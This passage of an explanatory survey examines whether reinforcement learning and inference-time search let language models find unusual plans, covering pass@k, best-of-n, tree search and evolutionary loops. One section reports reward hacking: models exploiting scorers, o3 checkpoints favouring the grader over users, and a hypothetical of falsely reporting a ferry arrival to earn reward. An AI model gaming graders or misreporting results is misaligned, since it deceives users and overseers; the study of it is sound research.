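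Training on easier problems can help a model learn to solve harder ones. Suppose a solution requires four moves, and the model makes each with a probability of 10%. It finds the solution about once in 10,000 attempts. An easier problem that needs only the first two moves has a success rate of 1%, so 15% of groups contain a success. If training on the easier problem raises the probability of both moves to 90%, and the model carries them over to the harder problem, its success rate on the harder problem rises from 0.01% to 0.81%. The share of groups containing a success then rises from 0.16% to 12%, and training can start to reinforce the other two moves. A chain of such problems could in principle lead to a plan that the base model would practically never have written.

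### What pass@k measures

To find out whether training has extended a model's abilities or only made it more consistent, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Researchers don't know *p*, so they draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

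where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The published figure is the average over all problems.

This average can rise for small *k* while it falls for large *k*. In this invented example, training makes one problem easy and eliminates a rare solution to another:

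| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

### The case that training only amplifies

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at *k* = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

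Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' lines of reasoning already exist in the base model. RLVR makes some of them more likely and others less likely. Six training algorithms gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm didn't explain the finding.

At large *k*, some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. Many of these studies use the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one answer followed from valid reasoning. The sample is small, but the programming results also suggest that the model wasn't just guessing, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole suite of tests.

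Their other evidence is weaker. They used perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-probability per token, to measure how unlikely the trained model's answers were under the base model. The answers were not unusual for the base model. But they tested only two problems this way, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive choice. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base model raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

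They also found that a model can gain abilities its base model lacks through distillation, which means training it on reasoning written by a stronger model. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at both small and large *k*. The network could therefore learn new abilities, but RLVR alone didn't produce them.

### Learning to combine skills

Liu, Diao and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that long enough reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Other researchers built artificial tasks in which they controlled what the model knew beforehand.

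Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, trained a model on individual functions that transform strings of text. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one function to the result of another, and it could do this even for combinations that weren't in its training data. The ability extended to chains of more than two functions and to a different task for which the model had learned only the basic skills. Training on the same data by next-token prediction did not produce any of these abilities.

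*OMEGA* (2025) appeared to show the opposite. It reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem required two together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a new kind of strategy.

The difference probably lies in what the training rewarded. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on isolated skills doesn't reliably teach a model to combine them, while training on combined tasks does and also improves the individual skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems improved performance on three-part problems. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on single problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared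 with 58%.

Reinforcement learning on tasks that combine skills helps only if the model sometimes succeeds at them. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested a model on chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. When the model first trained on worked examples of combinations, it reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50% with half as much training data as the failed run. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found the same with three small models. Even models that performed every basic skill reliably could fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training.

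Qu uses this to reconcile the two sides. If a base model already produces complete solutions occasionally, RLVR mostly amplifies them. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them correctly, RLVR can teach the combination, provided that something produces the first successes. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. Chen, Li and Niu (2025), in *rSIM*, saw an extreme case of missing skills. Models with half a billion parameters showed no habits such as checking their work, and GRPO improved them little. In one run, the reward rose to about 0.3 and then collapsed to zero.

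A model can learn combinations it has never seen. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) analyzed solutions to the number game Countdown as trees, in which each branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and use tree shapes that training hadn't included. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes.

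### A strategy that pretraining did not contain

The most detailed evidence for new strategies comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who invented a rewriting game so that they could check every move. The rules replace certain strings of letters with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They pretrained a small transformer on chains of single moves. Then they gave it long strings to reduce to one letter, rewarding it only when it wrote its moves in the right format and the final letter was correct. The model had only 256 tokens, too few for the usual one-move-at-a-time solution to the harder problems.

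The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge moves. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a" instead of writing "bc" first. No merged move had appeared as an action in pretraining, yet merged moves became more common than single ones about 12,500 iterations into training. A model trained only to imitate its own successful attempts learned faster at first, but then stalled and kept making many invalid moves.

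Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, showed a similar effect when simplifying logical circuits. After training, 16 attempts were enough for it to find short solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on one kind of circuit where training had never required them.

These strategies are new in a modest sense, since each shortcut compresses steps the model could already carry out. People learn algebra in much the same way. But compression can matter a lot when a planner has limited room, because it makes longer plans possible.

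Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked for new strategies in another artificial task and found none. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve arithmetic problems with scrambled number names. Each problem gave either the starting value or the result and asked for the other. One version learned only to work forwards, a second only to work backwards, and a third learned both but chose between them at random. They then trained all three on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

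The model with both methods learned to use each one on the right kind of problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. The other two levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The forward-only model didn't discover the backward method in thousands of attempts, although using it would have earned more reward. The two studies are consistent if merging two familiar moves takes one lucky attempt, while switching to a different method takes many changes at once, none of which increases reward alone.

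### How much does training change?

Experiments on artificial tasks can show that RLVR can teach a new combination, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what changed in Qwen3-4B when RLVR raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They first tested whether sharpening the base model's own probabilities would have the same effect as RLVR. They used power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, making likely answers much likelier. On easier problems, this recovered 18% of the improvement from RLVR. On the AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling and did no better overall than picking the likeliest token at every step. So RLVR does more than sharpen the base model's probabilities.

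Both models then ran side by side. The base model sampled each token as usual unless the two models ranked different tokens first, in which case the program used the trained model's choice. These disagreements occurred at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's choices there raised pass@1 to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the trained model's improvement over the base model. The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning once the trained model had made certain choices.

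Some of those choices were trivial. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin that way recovered 35% of the improvement by itself. Later choices contributed more, and simple rules couldn't reproduce them. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking a step, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. The timing of the checks apparently mattered. Three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, so it is hard to tell which replacements helped.

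The change is larger than the figure of 4% suggests. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model supplied about 250 tokens in each, and every one affected all the text after it. These tokens were, by definition, not the base model's top choices, so training had promoted options that the base model ranked lower, though perhaps only slightly.

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
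|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the trained one | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained model's lead over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. At 256 attempts, the combination solved more problems than the trained model. It also solved more than the base model, but that difference could be chance. Training had made the model's answers less varied, and this result suggests that much of that loss of variety wasn't necessary for the gain in accuracy.

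### Finishing, reliability and reach

A score can also rise because a model learns to answer before it runs out of tokens. In Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, this turned out to matter a lot. The study compared 20 published models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models from which their reinforcement learning had started. These starting models already reasoned at length in writing. Each model attempted every problem eight times, and Yang split the change in pass@1 into three parts:

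change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the gain from answering within the token limit more often. Reliability is the gain from being right more often when the model finishes. Reach is the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus any losses of the same kind.

With tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. With each model's own training limit, finishing added an average of 1.7 percentage points in physics, reliability added 2.6 and reach added 0.3. Across all four sets of physics and mathematics problems, reach added at most 2.1 points for any model.

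Eight attempts are too few to show that a problem is beyond a model, since a model with a 1% success rate fails all eight 92% of the time. Yang therefore examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. Through more sampling and reading, Yang ruled out all but five as problems beyond the starting model. For most of the other 139, the starting model found the answer when it had more attempts.

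However, the definition of reach leaves out some possible discoveries. If the starting model never solved a problem but ran out of tokens in some attempts, the gain counts as finishing or reliability. Such problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the improvement in physics. Even the merged moves in the rewriting game would probably count mostly as finishing under this definition, because the old method failed by being too long.

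The study also gives some support to the claim that longer training extends a model's reach, though most of what the models gained was better use of what they could already do. ProRL v2, a successor to the original ProRL model, trained for 3,000 steps. On physics at its own token limit, it gained by finishing more of its answers. But it also made two of the five confirmed discoveries, and counting problems that the starting model left unfinished would raise its reach to 6.7 points, far more than for any other model. Across the other models, longer training wasn't associated with greater reach.

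*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with models of 1.5 billion parameters. It examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a model, always choosing the likeliest token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples. These were easy cases, since it was right in 23.5% of single attempts.

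In another model, a short period of training mainly taught the answer format. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%, while the share that were correct regardless of format changed much less. Reasoning improved slowly, with the share of correct answers in any format rising from 30% to 41% over the next 2,000 steps.

### Expanding a model's reach with a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to avoid groups of attempts that all fail by changing the training problems and adding a little help. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of its ability. They picked ten problems that it solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it hadn't solved. A teacher supplied worked reasoning for these 20, and the model trained on it before starting ordinary GRPO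 on a suitable range of problems.

Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas standard RLVR lowered it by half a point. So training that includes reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves, and by much more than in the 20 models Yang studied.

The teacher's help complicates this conclusion. It provided only twenty worked solutions per round, but these were for problems that reinforcement learning couldn't solve alone. The solutions also demonstrated general habits, such as exploring several paths and checking for consistency. Gandhi and colleagues found that such habits can greatly increase how much a small model gains from training. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve. The result therefore supports the idea of stepping stones, but it doesn't show that a model can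 create them without a teacher.

Giving a model guidance during training doesn't always help, either. Yang gave an 8-billion-parameter model hints, a teacher's derivations and other guidance on how to set up difficult physics problems. The model used the guidance during training, but none of the four kinds Yang could evaluate clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. The runs were short, with at most sixty updates.

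### Possible in a thousand attempts or proposed by default

This dispute is about what a model can do given many attempts, but someone who asks for a plan usually sees only one. If a base model proposes an unusual but excellent plan once in 1,000 attempts, it will probably count as able to find that plan on a pass@1000 test. If RLVR then makes the plan the usual answer, as with the proof in Byrnes's invented example, critics can fairly say that training only amplified an existing plan, but the model now proposes by default a plan that people would rarely suggest.

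Reinforcement learning can therefore move a model away from human-typical plans even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right. It can also move a model toward them. If the standard method passes the check most often, training will make that method more dominant and may eliminate the rare alternatives. Zhang and colleagues' trained model was more accurate than the base model but less varied. In 16 answers to a problem, it used about three different openings, compared with almost 16 before training.

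Neither pass@*k* nor Yang's split can show whether RLVR makes plans less human-typical, because both count correct answers regardless of the method used. A model could solve problems it couldn't solve before by mastering a textbook technique. To find out, researchers would have to compare the trained model's solutions with people's solutions to the same problems.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of training. The largest models had 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematics problems with known answers. More computing power should extend what the simple mechanism can find, but slowly, since ten times as many attempts reach plans that are ten times rarer, or 3.3 more bits. Stepping stones could extend it much faster. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and tasks in which a model acts and sees the consequences might produce new abilities. A model can learn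 things from such feedback that its training text didn't contain.

### Training favours whatever earns reward

Training is more likely to reinforce a strategy that helps with many problems than a plan that solves just one. Suppose an approach appears in one attempt in 10,000. It will almost certainly not appear in 16 attempts at a single problem, but over 10,000 different problems with 16 attempts each, it will appear about 16 times. If it tends to earn reward, training can reinforce it each time it appears, and it becomes more common on every problem. This is one reason general habits such as checking an answer can spread even when solutions to individual problems don't.

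Reinforcement learning rewards any output that satisfies the checker, whether or not it solves the problem. In one of Yang's training runs, the model earned extra reward for correctly describing a problem's physical setup. It learned to exploit the scorer, and the run produced no usable result.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how such traits spread. It predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward itself. When training covers many environments, the model gets less practice at a trick that works in only one of them, while working out what the grader will accept is useful in all of them.

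*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) provides some evidence of this from OpenAI's own training. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, took versions of the reasoning model o3 from different stages of a run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

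This is a different question from whether RLVR extends a model's abilities, but it matters for how models choose plans. If a model had only stored plans that earned reward, a new belief about the grader should make little difference to what it does. A model that changes its behaviour to suit the belief is using an idea of what will score well. It could be following a simple learned rule or searching by comparing the reward it expects from possible actions, and the experiment doesn't show which.

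In either case, the result may be a plan people would not have proposed. Suppose the checker in the ferry example reads only the arrival time the model reports. Taking the ferry earns the reward, but so does taking the bridge and reporting an 8:30 arrival. The second plan works for every crossing, whether or not a ferry is running, so varied training would reinforce it more often.

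## How far from typical plans can search at inference time reach?

An outside program can search a trained model's proposals for a rare plan without changing the model's weights. How rare a plan it can find depends on how it uses its attempts and how good the evaluator is.

### Best-of-*n* selection

In the simplest method, the model writes *n* complete plans independently, the evaluator scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring plan. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this best-of-*N* with a verifier.

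The evaluator can only pick a plan that the model has sampled. By the pass@*k* formula, a plan with probability *p* has a 50% chance of appearing at least once in about 0.69/*p* attempts. That is about 6,900 attempts for the ferry plan, which has a probability of one in 10,000, and about 690 million for a plan with a probability of one in a billion.

Researchers measure how far selection moves the model's whole distribution with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average number of bits of selection over the plans that the program returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is at most

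ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

We can rank the model's plans by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a random plan is equally likely to have any rank *u*. The best of *n* plans has rank *u* with density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so selection makes plans of that rank *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely. The logarithm of this factor is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*. Since ln *u* averages −1/*n* for the best of *n*, the logarithm averages ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, for *n* = 1,000.

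Many papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound, and that it is close to the true divergence when the model rarely writes the same answer twice. If a model has just two equally likely answers, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds one bit. Similarly, in the bay crossing example, the program with 1,000 attempts returns the ferry 9.5% of the time and the tunnel nearly all the rest, a divergence of 4.7 bits.

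Search can raise a single plan's probability by more than the average, but never by more than a factor of *n*, the number of attempts. So 1,000 attempts provide at most 10 bits for any plan and a million provide at most 20, with each further bit requiring twice as many attempts.

### Finding a right answer and picking it out

In experiments with thousands of attempts per problem, results keep improving, but slowly. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage (average pass@*k*) usually rises along a smooth curve as the number of attempts grows. Bay and Yearick reanalyzed its data in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). On competition problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of attempts, but 98% of the problems had at least one right answer among 10,000 attempts. Some of these right answers may have been lucky guesses.

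Coverage rises slowly because problems vary widely in difficulty. The easy ones are solved within a few attempts, and the rest have very low success rates. Under a common model of how difficulty varies, the share of problems still unsolved after *n* attempts is proportional to *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where a small *α* means many very hard problems. If *α* is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

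A program without a checker must still choose one answer, and a popular method is to take the most common one. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 MATH problems. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and this figure barely improved after 64 attempts. If the answer a model is most likely to give is wrong, more attempts make the vote more certain to return it.

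Voting therefore doesn't help find unusual plans. It returns the model's most typical plan, much as a low temperature does, so a program that votes over 256 plans will propose the ferry less often than a single sample would.

### Searching over partial plans

Best-of-*n* discards a plan with nine excellent steps and one bad one. Tree search avoids this waste by scoring plans before they are complete:

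1. The model proposes several possible next steps for a partial plan.
2. The evaluator scores each extended plan.
3. The program drops the weak ones and continues from the strong ones.
4. If every continuation looks bad, the program returns to an earlier branch.

The evaluator is often a process reward model, a network trained to score intermediate steps. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) defines the model's task as estimating the probability that a partial solution is on the way to a correct one.

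Suppose the best plan has ten unusual steps, and the model proposes each one with a probability of 1 in 20, given the earlier ones. The whole plan's probability is then 0.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>−13</sup>, and best-of-*n* would need about 7 trillion complete plans for an even chance of generating it. But if a judge can reliably recognize each right step, the program needs an average of only 20 proposals per step, or 200 in total, to achieve the 43 bits of selection needed to find the plan.

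This result is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge:

| Judge of single steps | Chance of finding the ten-step plan |
|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% |
| Rejects 20% of right steps | 11% |
| Accepts 1% of wrong steps | 18% |

The 11% is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, which holds only if the judge rejects the same step every time it comes up. A judge that rejects a step because it looks odd will probably do that. If the rejections were random instead, the program could wait for the step to appear again, and would need 250 proposals instead of 200.

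Accepting wrong steps does even more damage, because 95 of every 100 proposals are wrong. If a judge accepts all five right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, an accepted step is right 84% of the time, and ten accepted steps in a row are all right only 18% of the time. The program can keep several partial plans in case one contains a wrong step, but this helps only if a later check exposes the mistake.

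*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* also considers a judge that can't evaluate partial solutions but gives useful scores to finished ones. The best the program can do then is return the finished solution with the highest score. In the ten-step example, it would again have to try trillions of plans, because the saving came entirely from the judge's ability to recognize progress.

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) found that tree search worked well with a perfect judge of plans, but that most open models of the time were mediocre at telling good plans from bad. Today's models are much stronger, but search still depends on the judge. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) warns that a search can exploit errors in step scores, and proposes choosing steps that still score well when the scores shift within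 plausible limits.

### Evolutionary loops

For many tasks, nobody can judge a half-finished solution. An evolutionary loop avoids this problem by scoring only complete candidates, and it puts earlier successes into the prompt so that the model can build on them. Google DeepMind pioneered this method with language models in FunSearch and extended it in 2025 with AlphaEvolve.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, which starts with a few simple computer programs that each attempt the task. A language model receives some of the better ones and writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores every version, and the best versions go into later prompts.

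The loop changes what the model is likely to write. Given only the request, the model may almost never write a particular excellent program, but that program may be a fairly obvious improvement on a very good one. As in tree search, a series of moderately unlikely changes can produce a result that was very unlikely at the start. Unlike in tree search, every intermediate version has to work well enough to earn a good score.

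FunSearch could evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, partly because it benefits from stronger models. Georgiev and colleagues mostly asked AlphaEvolve to write programs that themselves search for a mathematical object. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One compute-intensive call to the language model could therefore start a search that used little compute to go through millions of candidates, few of which any person or model would have proposed.

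The scores have to reward partial success. One geometry problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching cylinders gives no credit for a near miss, so the researchers based the score on distances instead, and AlphaEvolve did better. A hint also helped on another problem, where AlphaEvolve stalled until the researchers told it how good a solution was possible. It then found solutions of that quality. The researchers concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas where nobody had put in the time, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

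*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the edits such loops made in 121 recorded runs of 100 rounds each, using four open systems on mathematical and programming tasks. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed the program's basic design were more likely to improve the score, but the systems made them less often. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

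The chains of improvement were also short. In mathematics, a typical winning program was six edits from the starting program. As a rough guide, 100 attempts spread over six edits allow about 17 per edit, enough to find a chain in which each edit has a 6% chance. Such a chain has a joint probability of about one in 20 million, while best-of-100 can make a program at most 100 times as likely.

Many of the improvements needed less luck than this. When Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, they almost never got the same program, but the new programs typically scored about 76% as high as the originals. They also took programs from the middle of some mathematical runs and tuned only the numbers in them, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the run's final result. So a good part of the apparent discovery in these runs is tuning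 that a conventional optimizer can also do.

Newer systems give the language model more control over the search. According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), AlphaEvolve and similar systems use a search procedure that people designed in advance. *AgentDiscover* lets an agent decide which earlier attempts to read and what to try next, while a verifier still provides the scores. The trade-off, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026), is that evolutionary loops are easy to run in parallel, whereas an agent that tests hypotheses has to wait for each result before planning the next experiment.

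### Teams that share partial results

*Organon* (2026) lists two recent systems, CORAL and SwarmResearch, in which several agents explore a problem together. Sharing correct steps matters far more than the number of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each propose one next step per round, and a reliable judge shares the first right step with everyone. In the ten-step example, at least one agent will almost certainly find the right step in every round, so the team finishes in ten rounds, while a single agent needs about 200.

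The team can also find much rarer steps. If the model proposes each right step only once in 1,000 attempts, the whole plan has a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>. The team has a 63% chance of finding the next step in each round, so it completes the plan in about 16 rounds. 1,000 agents working separately and writing complete plans would improve the odds by a factor of only 1,000.

In a small-scale test, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with 2 to 20 parallel threads that built on each other's best results. With 20 threads, it beat the previous record much sooner but used more language model calls in total. Some runs also did better when they occasionally used a cheaper, weaker model, perhaps because its suggestions were more varied. A team of identical agents may keep proposing the same few steps.

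Sharing also spreads mistakes. If the judge accepts a step that is wrong, every agent builds on it.

### Which evaluators accept strange plans?

A proof checker tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It accepts a bizarre proof as readily as a textbook one and almost never accepts a wrong one, so a search that uses it can depart from human habits as far as the proposed proofs do. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

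Software tests are equally indifferent to style, but they cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. Suppose an attempt is right with probability *p*, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability *f*. The first attempt to pass is then right with probability

*p*/(*p* + *f*)

A search can reliably find a plan of probability *p* only if its evaluator accepts wrong plans at a rate well below *p*. If a right plan appears once in 10,000 attempts and the evaluator accepts a wrong plan once in 1,000, then 91% of the plans it accepts are wrong, however many attempts the search makes.

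Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied two programming benchmarks whose incomplete tests let some wrong programs pass. Weaker models wrote more of these programs, so no amount of resampling could bring them level with a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

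Longer searches find more elaborate loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring, for example when the evaluator was meant to check that a function was positive everywhere but tested it only at separate points. Pelleriti and colleagues had systems optimize a public score on programming tasks, then ran hidden tests. Two of the four systems did worse on the hidden tests for at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system gained 1,606.

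Closing such gaps takes work. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes agents that improved programs for solving logic problems. The researchers built a two-stage verifier by hand before the search began and called the verifier "not optional but foundational".

Where no formal check exists, researchers usually score plans with a network trained to predict human ratings. The network may have learned the raters' preference for familiar answers and give a low score to a good but unusual plan, like the judge that rejects correct steps. It may also give a high score to a bad plan of a kind missing from its training examples.

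A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* judges provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about two independent judges. If all nine learned from similar text, they may well give low scores to the same unusual plans.

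### When more search makes the result worse

With a learned judge, best-of-*n* can improve at first and then get worse as *n* grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains this by comparing the highest score among right answers with the highest score among wrong ones.

Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The highest of *n* scores is then about *μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *n*). For small *n*, the group with the higher mean usually wins. For large *n*, the second term dominates and the group with the wider spread wins. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the wrong ones catch up at around

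*n*\* = exp[(*μ*<sub>right</sub> − *μ*<sub>wrong</sub>)² / (2(*σ*<sub>wrong</sub> − *σ*<sub>right</sub>)²)]

For example, if right answers score one point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1.0 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, *n*\* is about 260. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, *n*\* falls to about 7.

Real judges often meet these conditions. Yano and colleagues had six reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. As *n* increased, accuracy often rose more slowly than coverage, levelled off or fell. The researchers then estimated *n*\* from the scores alone and stopped sampling when they reached it. This improved accuracy where the judge misled the search, but not elsewhere.

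These problems had known answers, and the researchers didn't measure how unusual each answer was. But a judge probably makes its largest errors on plans unlike those it learned from. If so, scores will vary most among unusual plans, and long searches will tend to return unusual plans, but mainly ones that the judge overrates.

More training data lets a judge support more search, though the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much selection can improve the true quality of answers:

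gain ≤ *σ*√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *σ* is the spread of true quality, *K* is the amount of selection in nats, *M* is the number of answer comparisons the judge learned from, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to the request. With best-of-1,000, *K* is at most 5.9, so the gain is at most 3.4 standard deviations. To support that much selection, the judge needs at least about 180 relevant comparisons. To support twice as much, it needs at least 68,000.

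They tested the role of data by training small judges on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as true. Each judge then selected from up to 8,192 answers. The best true gain closely followed the predicted square root of ln *M*. Almost by definition, few comparisons are relevant to an unusual plan, so the judge's data may limit the search long before the number of attempts does.

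One remedy is to lower the scores of answers that the judge is unsure about. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that with this kind of correction, accuracy on grade-school mathematics kept rising with *n*, whereas with ordinary best-of-*n* it rose and then fell. It also warns that too much caution stops a program from choosing better answers that are only slightly unfamiliar. It is therefore hard to lower the scores of unusual plans that would fail without also lowering the scores of some that would work.

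### Plans without a cheap check

Most plans outside mathematics and software have no equivalent of a proof checker. A company may not learn for years whether a business strategy works, and it can't try 10,000 strategies and keep the best. Other people react to a plan, so the same plan may fail the second time. The goal itself is often too vague to score.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a middle case, in which a real test exists but can be run only sparingly, and a judge that needs fewer resources can rank the candidates first. Suppose a team can run ten real tests and wants to find a plan that the model proposes once in 10,000 attempts. The program generates 10,000 candidates, the judge picks ten, and the team tests those. The judge has to supply about 10 bits of selection, and the real tests supply the last 3.3. The judge doesn't have to rank the right plan first, but the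 search fails if it leaves that plan out of the top ten for being unusual.

A model could also predict each plan's outcome and score it. This works well where the prediction is a calculation, as with the ferry's arrival time, or where a program can test code in a sandbox before running it on a real system. Elsewhere, errors accumulate with each step. A model that predicts each step's result correctly 95% of the time gets all 20 steps of a plan right only 36% of the time.

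The model's predictions are also likely to be least accurate for unusual plans, where a search depends on them most. Training data contains many accounts of what happened when people did the usual thing, but few or none about plans that nobody has tried. Among thousands of simulated plans, the one with the best predicted outcome may be the one with the largest prediction error.

An agent with a good simulator may still use it badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a model of their environment to preview the results of their actions. The agents hesitated, over-analyzed and misinterpreted the simulations.

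An agent can avoid long predictions by taking one step, observing what happens and planning again. Feedback on each step then comes from its real result, which doesn't favour familiar steps. This suits tasks where feedback comes quickly and the agent can undo its mistakes, such as repairing software or looking for a cheaper supplier. It doesn't suit a plan that depends on one irreversible step or looks like a failure until the end. Search for such plans can be no better than the model's ability to evaluate a plan that nobody has tried.

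## Have language models found plans that people had not?

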